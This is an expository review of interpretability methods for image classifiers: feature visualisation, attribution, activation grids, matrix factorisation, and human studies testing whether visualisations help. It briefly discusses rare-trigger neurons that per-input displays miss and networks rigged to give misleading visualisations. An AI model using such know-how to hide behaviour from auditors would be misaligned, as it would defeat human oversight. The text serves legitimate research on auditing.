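An alternative to optimising an image is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the target most. These photographs, called dataset examples, are always realistic, and they show variety without an extra term in an optimisation objective. Researchers can also include photographs that activate the target weakly or moderately, while an optimised image normally shows only the extreme.

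Photographs are harder to interpret than they seem, however. Erhan and colleagues noted that someone has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, when perhaps only a small part of each one matters. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that learned features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, and sometimes to just one, so the paper shows those patches instead of whole images.

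Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause. If all the photographs that activate a channel show lawn mowers on grass, the channel might detect mowers, grass or both. Optimisation starts from noise, so if it adds grass, the likely reason is that grass raises the activation.

In *Inceptionism*, a Google post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for the class "dumbbell", and every image included a muscular arm. They suggested that the network may never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Photographs alone would have shown that arms and dumbbells go together, but not that arms contributed to the network's score. An inspector would want to find this kind of mistake, in which something that isn't part of an object raises the network's score for it.

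A stronger prior weakens this argument. The lawn-mower example comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who took grass in one of their optimised images as evidence that the neuron had learned to respond to it. But their generator had learned from photographs in which mowers presumably tend to stand on grass, so the grass could have come from the generator. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a scale from unrestricted optimisation to dataset examples. Methods closer to dataset examples give more realistic images but carry a greater risk of misleading correlations.

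### From small patches to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues obtained the earliest results with networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels square. They started from nine different random images for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because they had expected a unit in the third layer to have many different maxima. With patches 20 pixels square, the different starting points no longer led to a single pattern, and the researchers doubted that a simple picture of such a unit would still exist for larger images.

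In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues produced recognisable images from a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They said they were the first to do so for such a network. Much of the later progress came from better ways to suppress noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of these methods and came with code and a tool that showed a network's activations live as someone moved in front of a webcam.

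Mordvintsev and colleagues published their post that June, and the technique became known as DeepDream. They could start from a photograph instead of noise and use a whole layer as the target. The algorithm strengthened whatever the layer already detected faintly. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, each step made it more bird-like, which activated the bird detectors more and made the next step stronger. Early layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and later ones produced whole animals and buildings. This gives a rough idea of how abstract a layer's features are. But the photograph and the training data also strongly affect the result, so a network trained mostly on animals will produce animals from almost any cloud.

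*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came from the same line of work as the 2017 article, and its code was released in 2018 as Lucid, an open-source library. Lucid's online notebooks let anyone reproduce the images in a browser without installing anything.

### Newer vision models

The 2017 method did not work well on the larger networks that followed. Fel and colleagues found that on vision transformers it produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have, however many transformations they added. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and thought that favouring broad waves might no longer be enough in very deep models.

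Their remedy, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases. This rules out excess fine detail and halves the number of values to optimise. To test whether the images showed their intended class, Fel and colleagues ran them through six other classifiers. For images made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the classifiers recognised 64% to 96% of those made with MACO, but only 25% to 61% of those made with the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that, because the magnitudes are fixed, MACO may be unable to show an unnatural texture that a network relies on.

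In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) matched the activations of real images instead of maximising the target's activation. Their method records how strongly each channel responds across real images that activate the target, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. They tested the results with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. For one large vision transformer, CLIP identified the intended class in 68% of VITAL's images, compared with 65% of real photographs, 4% of MACO's images and 2% of those from the 2017 method.

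These scores are impressive, but a method that copies the statistics of banana photographs should produce an image that resembles a banana. Copying these statistics also brings back the problem with dataset examples. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the generated image may include one whether or not the network uses it. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the target, so the result depends partly on how well they can estimate those contributions.

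### Features that are not single neurons

Much of the newest work visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The algorithm can calculate a gradient for any of these features, so it can visualise them just as it would a neuron. *SALVE* (2025) does this much as older methods did, using random noise, penalties on large pixel values and total variation, and random transformations.

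Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one extreme image is a poor summary of a feature. They want a set of images that are both natural and strongly activating, and define the probability of drawing image x as

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. With β = 1, an image that activates the feature by 2 more than an equally natural one is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to appear. To draw such images, they use a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in stages, and nudge each stage in the direction that raises the activation.

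Zhou and colleagues tested their diffusion-based method on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. People rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images showed a shared idea. The method's images averaged 2.9, compared with 1.9 for MACO. But the diffusion model is a learned prior, and Zhou and colleagues accept that it may hide evidence that the network uses but that looks unnatural. An overseer searching for strange or unintended features therefore has reason to use a less restrictive method as well.

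A related approach, *DEXTER* (2025), searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that activate chosen neurons. The prompt is easy to read, but Zhou and colleagues object that many features can't be described well in words.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies feature visualisation to learned features inside an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For one feature, the dataset examples had no object or texture in common. The optimised images all showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and on a second look the examples shared that diagonal composition. Starting the optimisation from random noise produced only more noise, so the researchers started from pictures the model had generated while they artificially boosted the feature. Those pictures had no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal in the optimised images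 is unlikely to have come from them. However, the strongest optimised image raised the feature's activation to 10.6, while its highest activation in normal use was between 3 and 4. The diagonal interpretation is well supported because the real examples share the pattern, but the optimised images alone would not show how the feature behaves at ordinary strengths.

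## How do the "building blocks of interpretability" combine into something a person can read?

A feature visualisation shows what a channel responds to in general. To understand why a network gave a particular answer, an overseer also needs to know whether the channel responded to the input and whether that response affected the answer. To show this, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines feature visualisation with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output, and matrix factorisation, which condenses thousands of activations into a few groups. The article's main example is InceptionV1's response to a photograph of a Labrador retriever puppy and a kitten.

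### A dictionary of pictures

For this photograph, each position in the layer mixed4d has 528 activations, one per channel. These numbers alone mean little, even to an expert. The Google post that announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* contrasts "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired".

A semantic dictionary gives an overseer the more useful description. Researchers first generate an image for every channel, which they need to do only once because the weights stay the same. They then pick a position in the photograph, sort the activations there from strongest to weakest, and show each channel's image beside its activation. At a position on the puppy's ear, the top entry might be a picture of a floppy ear, followed by one of fur.

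Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used pictures because written labels lose information. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some familiar sights, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no good name, and a network may also learn things for which people have no concept. For a network that processes sound, audio clips would be the natural substitute for pictures.

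A picture still needs interpreting, though, and a single image can mislead, as it did with the fur channel in mixed4a.

### The whole photograph at once

The layer mixed4d has 196 positions, and few people would want to read 196 dictionaries. An activation grid replaces each dictionary with a single image that represents all the channels active at that position, in proportion to their strength. If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and the fur channel 2, the algorithm looks for an image that maximises

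4 × (its floppy-ear activation) + 2 × (its fur activation)

The result should look mostly like an ear, with some fur. The images, arranged in a 14-by-14 grid, form a rough copy of the photograph, rebuilt from what the layer detected.

*Activation Grids*, a code notebook that accompanies the article, explains that neighbouring images may not match if each is generated separately. One dog's snout might face left and the next one right. The improved code sorts the activations into six groups and gives each group a shared image. Every picture in the grid then mixes its own image with the shared ones, which makes it easier for the algorithm to produce images that match. Some of a grid's smoothness therefore comes from the code, so an overseer should not take it as evidence about the network.

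The article also scales each picture by the overall strength of the activations at its position, so pictures are smaller where the layer detected little. Comparing grids from several layers shows how the network builds its description of the animals. The grid for layer mixed3a, which has 784 positions by Szegedy and colleagues' figures, shows mostly edges. Grids for later layers show textures, and then ears, snouts and heads.

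*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extends the idea from one photograph to many. It averages similar activations from a large set of images, draws a picture for each average, and labels the picture with the class that the average most supports. An atlas gives a better overview than a grid of what InceptionV1 can represent, but a grid is more useful for explaining a single answer.

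### What contributed to the answer

A grid shows what the network detected, but much of that may have no bearing on the classification. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimate the contribution of a neuron with activation a to a class score S as

attribution = a × ∂S/∂a

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to three channels for the classes "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

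| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, Labrador | Attribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Pointed ear | 3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Fur | 6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The floppy-ear channel favours Labrador over tiger cat by 3.2, and the pointed-ear channel favours tiger cat by 2.4. The fur channel has the highest activation, so it would come first in a semantic dictionary, but it doesn't help separate the two classes.

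Researchers more often apply attribution to the input pixels and display the result as a heat map called a saliency map. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little without its neighbours and changes value with brightness or contrast, and that a saliency map covers only one class at a time. They applied attribution to hidden layers instead, so an overseer can check whether a floppy ear detected at some position contributed to the output, rather than whether the colour of one pixel did.

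The formula gives a value for every cell in a layer's cube of activations, and these values can be added up in two simple ways. Adding across channels gives a total for each position. The article's display condenses these totals for all 1,000 classes into a single map. Adding across positions gives a total for each channel, so the overseer can see how much floppy ears contributed but not which ear did. The target can also be a channel in a later layer, so someone who finds that floppy ears mattered can look for the earlier channels that made the floppy-ear channel respond.

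The researchers adjusted the gradient to make the maps by position easier to read. InceptionV1 has pooling layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so if two neighbours have activations of 6 and 4, the whole gradient goes to the 6. The researchers instead split it in proportion, 60% to 40%, and cancelled the checkerboard patterns that pooling leaves in the gradient. As a result, the maps no longer follow the network's exact gradient.

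Any total can also hide contributions that cancel out. If the floppy-ear channel adds 3 to the Labrador score at one position and subtracts 3 at another, its total is zero and the channel looks irrelevant. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in ResNet-50, another image classifier, by adding up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This link weakened in later layers, so a single total per channel hides more near the input than near the output.

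### When two inputs share the credit

Multiplying activation by gradient works perfectly for a weighted sum but fails when inputs interact. For the weighted sum 3p + 4q, with p = 2 and q = 1, the formula assigns 6 to p and 4 to q, which add up to the output of 10.

If f = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, the gradient for a is 3, so a's attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for b is 2, so b's attribution is 3 × 2 = 6. Each figure makes sense alone, because setting either input to zero would remove the whole output. But the attributions add up to 12 and the output is only 6, so an overseer who took them as shares of the output would count the same 6 twice.

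To get each input's actual share of the output, one can start with both inputs at zero, raise them to their final values, and credit each change in the output to the input that caused it. The shares then depend on the path the inputs take from zero to those values.

| Route from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a, then b | 0 | 6 |
| Raise b, then a | 6 | 0 |
| Raise both together in a straight line | 3 | 3 |

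On the top route, raising a changes nothing while b is still zero, so b gets all the credit. All three routes account for exactly 6, and nothing in the function makes one of them correct, which is called path-dependence.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed always taking the straight line. Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient at every point on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

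attribution to xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, b has reached 3t after a fraction t of the journey, so the gradient for a is 3t. Its average over the journey is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the 3 in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values.

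Integrated gradients also handles functions that level off. Suppose the Labrador score rises from 0 to 1 as the floppy-ear activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives the channel no credit, although it produced the whole rise. Integrated gradients gives it a credit of 1. An overseer who relies on activation times gradient can therefore miss a channel that has already had its full effect.

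However, the straight line is only one possible choice. Another method averages the credit over every order in which the inputs could rise. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that the proofs in favour of integrated gradients rely on a class of methods and a path fixed in advance.

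Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used the simple attribution formula because their displays would work with almost any other, and would improve as attribution methods improved. They did not claim to have found the right method.

### From 528 channels to six groups

Activations in a layer often rise and fall together. The puppy's ear may activate a dozen channels at several neighbouring positions, and an overseer would rather see these as one item. Matrix factorisation finds such groups automatically.

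The method first flattens the layer's cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. For mixed4d, this table has 196 rows and 528 columns. The method then approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones. One gives the strength of each group at each position, and the other gives the mixture of channels that makes up each group. With six groups, the smaller tables are 196 × 6 and 6 × 528, so together they hold 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

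A smaller invented example has three positions and three channels:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointed ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Puppy's muzzle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitten's head | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two groups nearly reproduce the activations. A "puppy" group has the channel mixture (2, 1, 0) and strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. A "kitten" group has the mixture (0, 1, 2) and strengths of 0, 0 and 2. Multiplying each mixture by its strengths and adding the results reproduces every entry except the pointed-ear activation of 1 on the puppy's muzzle, which becomes 0. The summary describes the animals well but omits the odd response, which may be what an overseer was looking for.

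The article uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in either small table. This suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, which are never negative either. It also means the groups cannot cancel each other out. NMF reproduces the activations less efficiently than an unrestricted method, but in Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues' experience its groups are more independent and easier to interpret.

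Each group gets its own feature visualisation and attribution. In an example run on the puppy and kitten, six groups in mixed4d made these contributions to the two class scores. The groups are ordered by where they are strongest in the photograph, from left to right.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
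| 5 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

The two leftmost groups provide nearly all the support for Labrador, and the two rightmost provide most of the support for tiger cat. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, like the fur channel in the invented example. A person can understand this table in a few seconds, which nobody could do with 103,488 separate attributions.

Each photograph needs its own groups. Groups in different layers also may not match, so the researchers devised a way to make earlier groups fit later ones. Suppose an activation of 4 contributes +3 to one later group and −1 to another. Before forming the earlier groups, the algorithm ignores the signs and splits the activation into parts of 3 and 1. Parts that affect different later groups then tend to end up in different earlier groups. The researchers said they wouldn't be surprised if a better method replaced this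 one.

The groups also depend on what is factorised. Factorising activations best summarises what the network detected. Factorising gradients favours whatever would change the answer, and factorising attributions favours whatever produced it. The article's groups come from activations. Melander and colleagues compared activations with attributions across 50,000 photographs, using a sparse autoencoder instead of NMF so that the same groups applied to every photograph. They calculated attributions with integrated gradients because they found that multiplying activations by gradients was prone to noise.

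Groups of attributions matched ImageNet classes more closely than groups of activations did, especially in the middle layers. To test whether the groups mattered, the researchers switched off some of the channels in them. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on these spiders but had little effect on other classes. On average, this effect required removing fewer channels when they came from groups of attributions. This is good evidence that an overseer who wants to know what caused an answer should group attributions rather than activations.

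Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) also applied grouping to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They used a variant of NMF that allows negative numbers in one of the two small tables, and applied it to activations in MLP layers, where a single neuron often encodes several concepts.

### A grammar for interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also sets out a grammar for describing any display of a network's internals. Each element of a display has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as feature visualisations or an ordinary chart. The designer also chooses which layers to show and how to divide them, whether into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering can change what appears.

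| Display | Content | Style | Division of the layer | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualisation | Neurons | Sort by strength |
| Activation grid | Activations | Feature visualisation | Positions | None |
| Attribution map | Attributions | Heat map | Positions | Condense 1,000 classes into one map |
| Comparison of two classes | Activations and attributions | Feature visualisation and heat map | Channels | Keep the channels that matter most to either class |

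The article's opening figure compares two classes, Labrador and tiger cat. It shows the overseer a picture of each important channel in mixed4d and the evidence that channel provides for each class. Pointing at a channel brings up a heat map of where it was active. If the heat map showed the floppy-ear channel active on the kitten, the overseer would have found a misfiring detector. None of the simpler displays would connect that detector to the classification.

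The grammar is most useful for finding combinations that nobody has tried. For example, an earlier technique estimates which training photographs most influenced a network's answer. Treating those photographs as one more kind of content would let an overseer ask which of them did most to make the floppy-ear channel respond, or which most strengthened its effect on the Labrador score. The researchers also wanted displays that compare two networks, or one network at different points in training, but these require a way to match the neurons.

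### What a readable display leaves out

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted their displays to be "human-scale", meaning that a person can take them in. At one second per neuron, a person would need almost 29 hours to look through mixed4d for a single photograph. Looking through its 528 channels instead would take about nine minutes but wouldn't show where each one was active. The six groups take seconds to view and leave out still more. The researchers accepted that every way of grouping activations loses information, including factorisation, which gives the designer more control over what to lose.

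Keeping only the largest contributions is also risky. Suppose six channels each add 0.5 to the Labrador score and the other 522 each add 0.01. Together the six add 3 and the rest add 5.22, so a display of the top six would leave out most of the evidence. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that going through the many channels with slight effects would take hours.

A more serious limitation for an overseer who must rule out a hidden danger is that each display describes the network's response to only one input. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger has zero activation on every ordinary photograph, so it also has zero attribution and does not appear in any dictionary, grid or group. Someone could study thousands of these displays without learning that the neuron matters. In Hubinger's terms, the displays offer best-case transparency, and making them more readable does not bring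 them closer to worst-case transparency.

### Can the pictures and the numbers be trusted?

The article ends with doubts about its displays, which are useful only if a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and its picture shows that meaning correctly. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues cited checks from their earlier work on feature visualisation, in which many of InceptionV1's neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. Others were polysemantic, responding to unrelated things such as cats and cars. For these, the researchers suggested showing several pictures for each dictionary entry, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons.

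"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also acknowledges that adversarial examples can fool a single detector, just as they can fool a whole network. It argues that a detector can be worth knowing about even if it makes mistakes, and that the mistakes can be interesting. This is a reasonable answer for someone trying to explain an error that has already happened, but it helps much less with predicting errors, because the picture of a floppy ear doesn't show what else might activate the channel.

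Olah and colleagues were more worried about attribution. For *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built two networks that classify handwritten digits and always give the same answers. One used pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other used values from −1 to 0, with its first layer adjusted to compensate. The gradients were identical, but multiplying them by the pixel values gave different heat maps. A black pixel with a gradient of 0.5, for example, has an attribution of 0 in the first network and −0.5 in the second.

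Integrated gradients had the same problem with a baseline of zeros. Using a black image as the baseline solved it for constant shifts in pixel values. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the values by a chequered pattern instead, the pattern appeared in the heat map, although it had no effect on the network's answers. This objection should matter less in hidden layers, because a neuron with an activation of zero passes nothing on to the next layer, whereas the number that stands for black is arbitrary.

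Path-dependence is harder to dismiss. The researchers suggested that displays could show how much an attribution changes with the path. They also argued that path-dependence is of little concern between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. For layers further apart, attribution from high-level features to the output was, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to the input. They believed path-dependence did not dominate their results, but offered no measurements.

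The argument about neighbouring layers holds for the weighted sum but not always for the ReLU that follows. In the toy stripe detector, the output neuron activates only when both channels do. Raising one channel's activation from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and raising the other then brings it to 1. Whichever channel is raised last gets all the credit, just as with f = ab. How often this happens in a real network depends on how often its neurons need several inputs at once to activate.

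Integrated gradients is one of a class of attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if it treats inputs separately when they do not interact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for networks of realistic complexity, such methods may do no better than random guessing at showing whether raising an input would raise the output.

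An example with one input shows why. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 2 at x = 2. With zero as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution at x = 2 to be 2 for both functions. Yet a small increase in x would raise the first function's output and lower the second's. The plain gradient at x = 2 distinguishes them, because it is +1 for the first function and −2 for the second.

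The article's formula is not complete, as the example f = ab showed, so the theorem does not apply to it. Since ReLU activations are never negative, a positive attribution means that slightly raising the activation would raise the score. But we can't tell from it what would happen to the score if the floppy ear disappeared altogether. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then answering that question directly by running the model many times with altered inputs.

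Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also held that a trustworthy display should not mislead its users, even when everything on it is accurate, and they admitted that theirs could be improved. An overseer who sees a floppy ear, a heat map centred on the puppy's ear and a large contribution to "Labrador retriever" will probably conclude that the ear was decisive. Even if all three are correct, the network might have produced the same label without the ear.

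## Do feature visualisations help people predict what a network does?

A clear feature visualisation can make people feel that they understand a channel, whether or not they do. Researchers check this by asking people to predict how the network will respond to images they have not seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

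P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people are right 60% of the time without a picture and 67% with one, the picture improves their accuracy by 7 percentage points. Most of the experiments also compare optimised images with photographs that strongly activate the same channel, because the photographs are easier to obtain.

### Which photograph activates the channel more?

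*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiments on InceptionV1's hidden channels. Participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. These examples were either photographs or images optimised with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

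The 10 participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no examples. The optimised images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. They were also less confident, and their correct answers took 3.7 seconds longer on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Many publications present a channel with a single example image. With only one image, participants chose correctly about 65% of the time if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph.

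People who knew this kind of network did not do significantly better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or for being easy to interpret.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable for everyday use of a classifier, but an overseer may also worry about inputs unlike any photograph in the collection, which this experiment did not test. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by choosing test photographs from the two extremes of a channel's range, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score.

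### Which part of the photograph matters?

The main argument for optimised images was that they separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of averaged colour covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel strongly, which should be easy for anyone who knows what the channel responds to.

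| Help available, or rule followed | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No example images | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainest area | 63% |

The optimised images improved people's predictions by about 7 points, no more than photographs did, and people who saw them did only 4 points better than a rule that ignores the channel. This is evidence against the claim that optimisation gives people a special understanding of causes.

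However, the task may not be sensitive enough to settle the matter. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that mattered most, which nearly gave the answer away, yet they helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits. On some trials the two squares had similar effects, so there was little difference to detect. The researchers also did not select channels for which photographs would mislead, such as a dumbbell detector that partly responds to arms. If such channels are rare, a random sample would show little of the benefit that optimisation is meant to bring.

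Fel and colleagues used much the same task to test their MACO method. Their 174 participants judged class scores in three networks, including a vision transformer. Participants made significantly better choices with MACO's images than with images from the 2017 method, and results with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from results with no images. No group saw photographs in place of the visualisations, so the study does not show that MACO's images help more than photographs. A class score is also easier to judge than a hidden channel, because someone who recognises a banana in the visualisation knows which part of the photograph to keep visible.

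Other studies use a weaker test, which is whether people can recognise what an image shows. Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants rate how well their VITAL images matched a given word or set of photographs, and describe other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. These scores show that people can tell what the images depict, but someone who recognises a dumbbell in an image can't tell from that whether the network would recognise a dumbbell without an arm.

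### Are larger or newer networks easier to interpret?

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more room to give each feature its own channel. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks, from InceptionV1 to one with about 13 times as many weights. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 participants did the two-photograph task for 767 units, most of them channels.

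None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, then almost a decade old. People scored around 80% with photographs, which helped them more than optimised images did for every network. Other researchers had expected one of the networks, trained to resist adversarial examples, to produce clearer visualisations. Its optimised images did help people more than those of the ordinary version, but still much less than photographs did.

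For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These are still unusually strong examples, since only about 1% of photographs would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly, but little about how it behaves just below that level.

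Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to. In the 2023 experiment, participants had scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for the ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for the transformer, so the two networks' order reverses.

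This weakens comparisons between networks more than it weakens the case for photographs. Borowski and colleagues also ran their test without the weakly activating examples. Leaving them out removes the easiest way to eliminate an answer, and photographs still did better than optimised images.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out wrong options. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in a few words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and the analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

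| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

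All four general-purpose networks did worse than ViT-B, the network of similar size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. Overseers should therefore not treat their feeling that they understand a network as evidence that they do.

Features that were active in a small, well-defined area were easier to interpret, and DINOv3's training encourages such features. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to establish this. Even a large correlation of −0.77 between segmentation performance and one of their measures was not statistically significant. The study also does not isolate the value of feature visualisation, because everyone saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heat maps.

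### Does the network process these images as it does photographs?

People might do poorly because the pictures are hard to read, or because the pictures do not reflect what happens when the network processes a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility without human participants. They generated an image for each of InceptionV1's classes and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs.

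For the class "cat", for example, they measured how similar the activations for the cat visualisation were to those for cat photographs. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the cat visualisation resembled cat photographs no more than a photograph of a pizza would in those layers. The score rose only in the last third.

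Some difference is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unnatural colours and still show what matters. But the low scores extended into layers that detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to activate the same detectors as a photo of one. The network seems to process the two kinds of image partly differently, even when it gives the same answer. The experiment used only class visualisations, so images made for hidden channels might do better. A visualisation could also pass the test and still be unreliable.

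Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading with little or no change in how it classifies ordinary photographs. They conclude that an auditor who did not train the network should not rely on its visualisations.

### What a maximum cannot guarantee

Knowing which input maximises a unit's activation usually reveals little about its activation on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this in a set of theorems.

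Suppose two units both have their minimum activation, 0, on image A and their maximum, 1, on image B. As A gradually blends into B, the first unit might stay near 0 until the blend is almost entirely B, while the second might jump to nearly 1 as soon as a trace of B appears. Someone who has seen only A and B cannot tell which unit they have. Their safest guess for the activation halfway through the blend is 0.5, but the first unit is near 0 there and the second is near 1, so the guess is wrong by about 0.5 either way.

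The researchers proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than this halfway guess. No method can even guarantee correctly telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Assuming that the function is always rising, or convex (curved upwards like a bowl), doesn't help.

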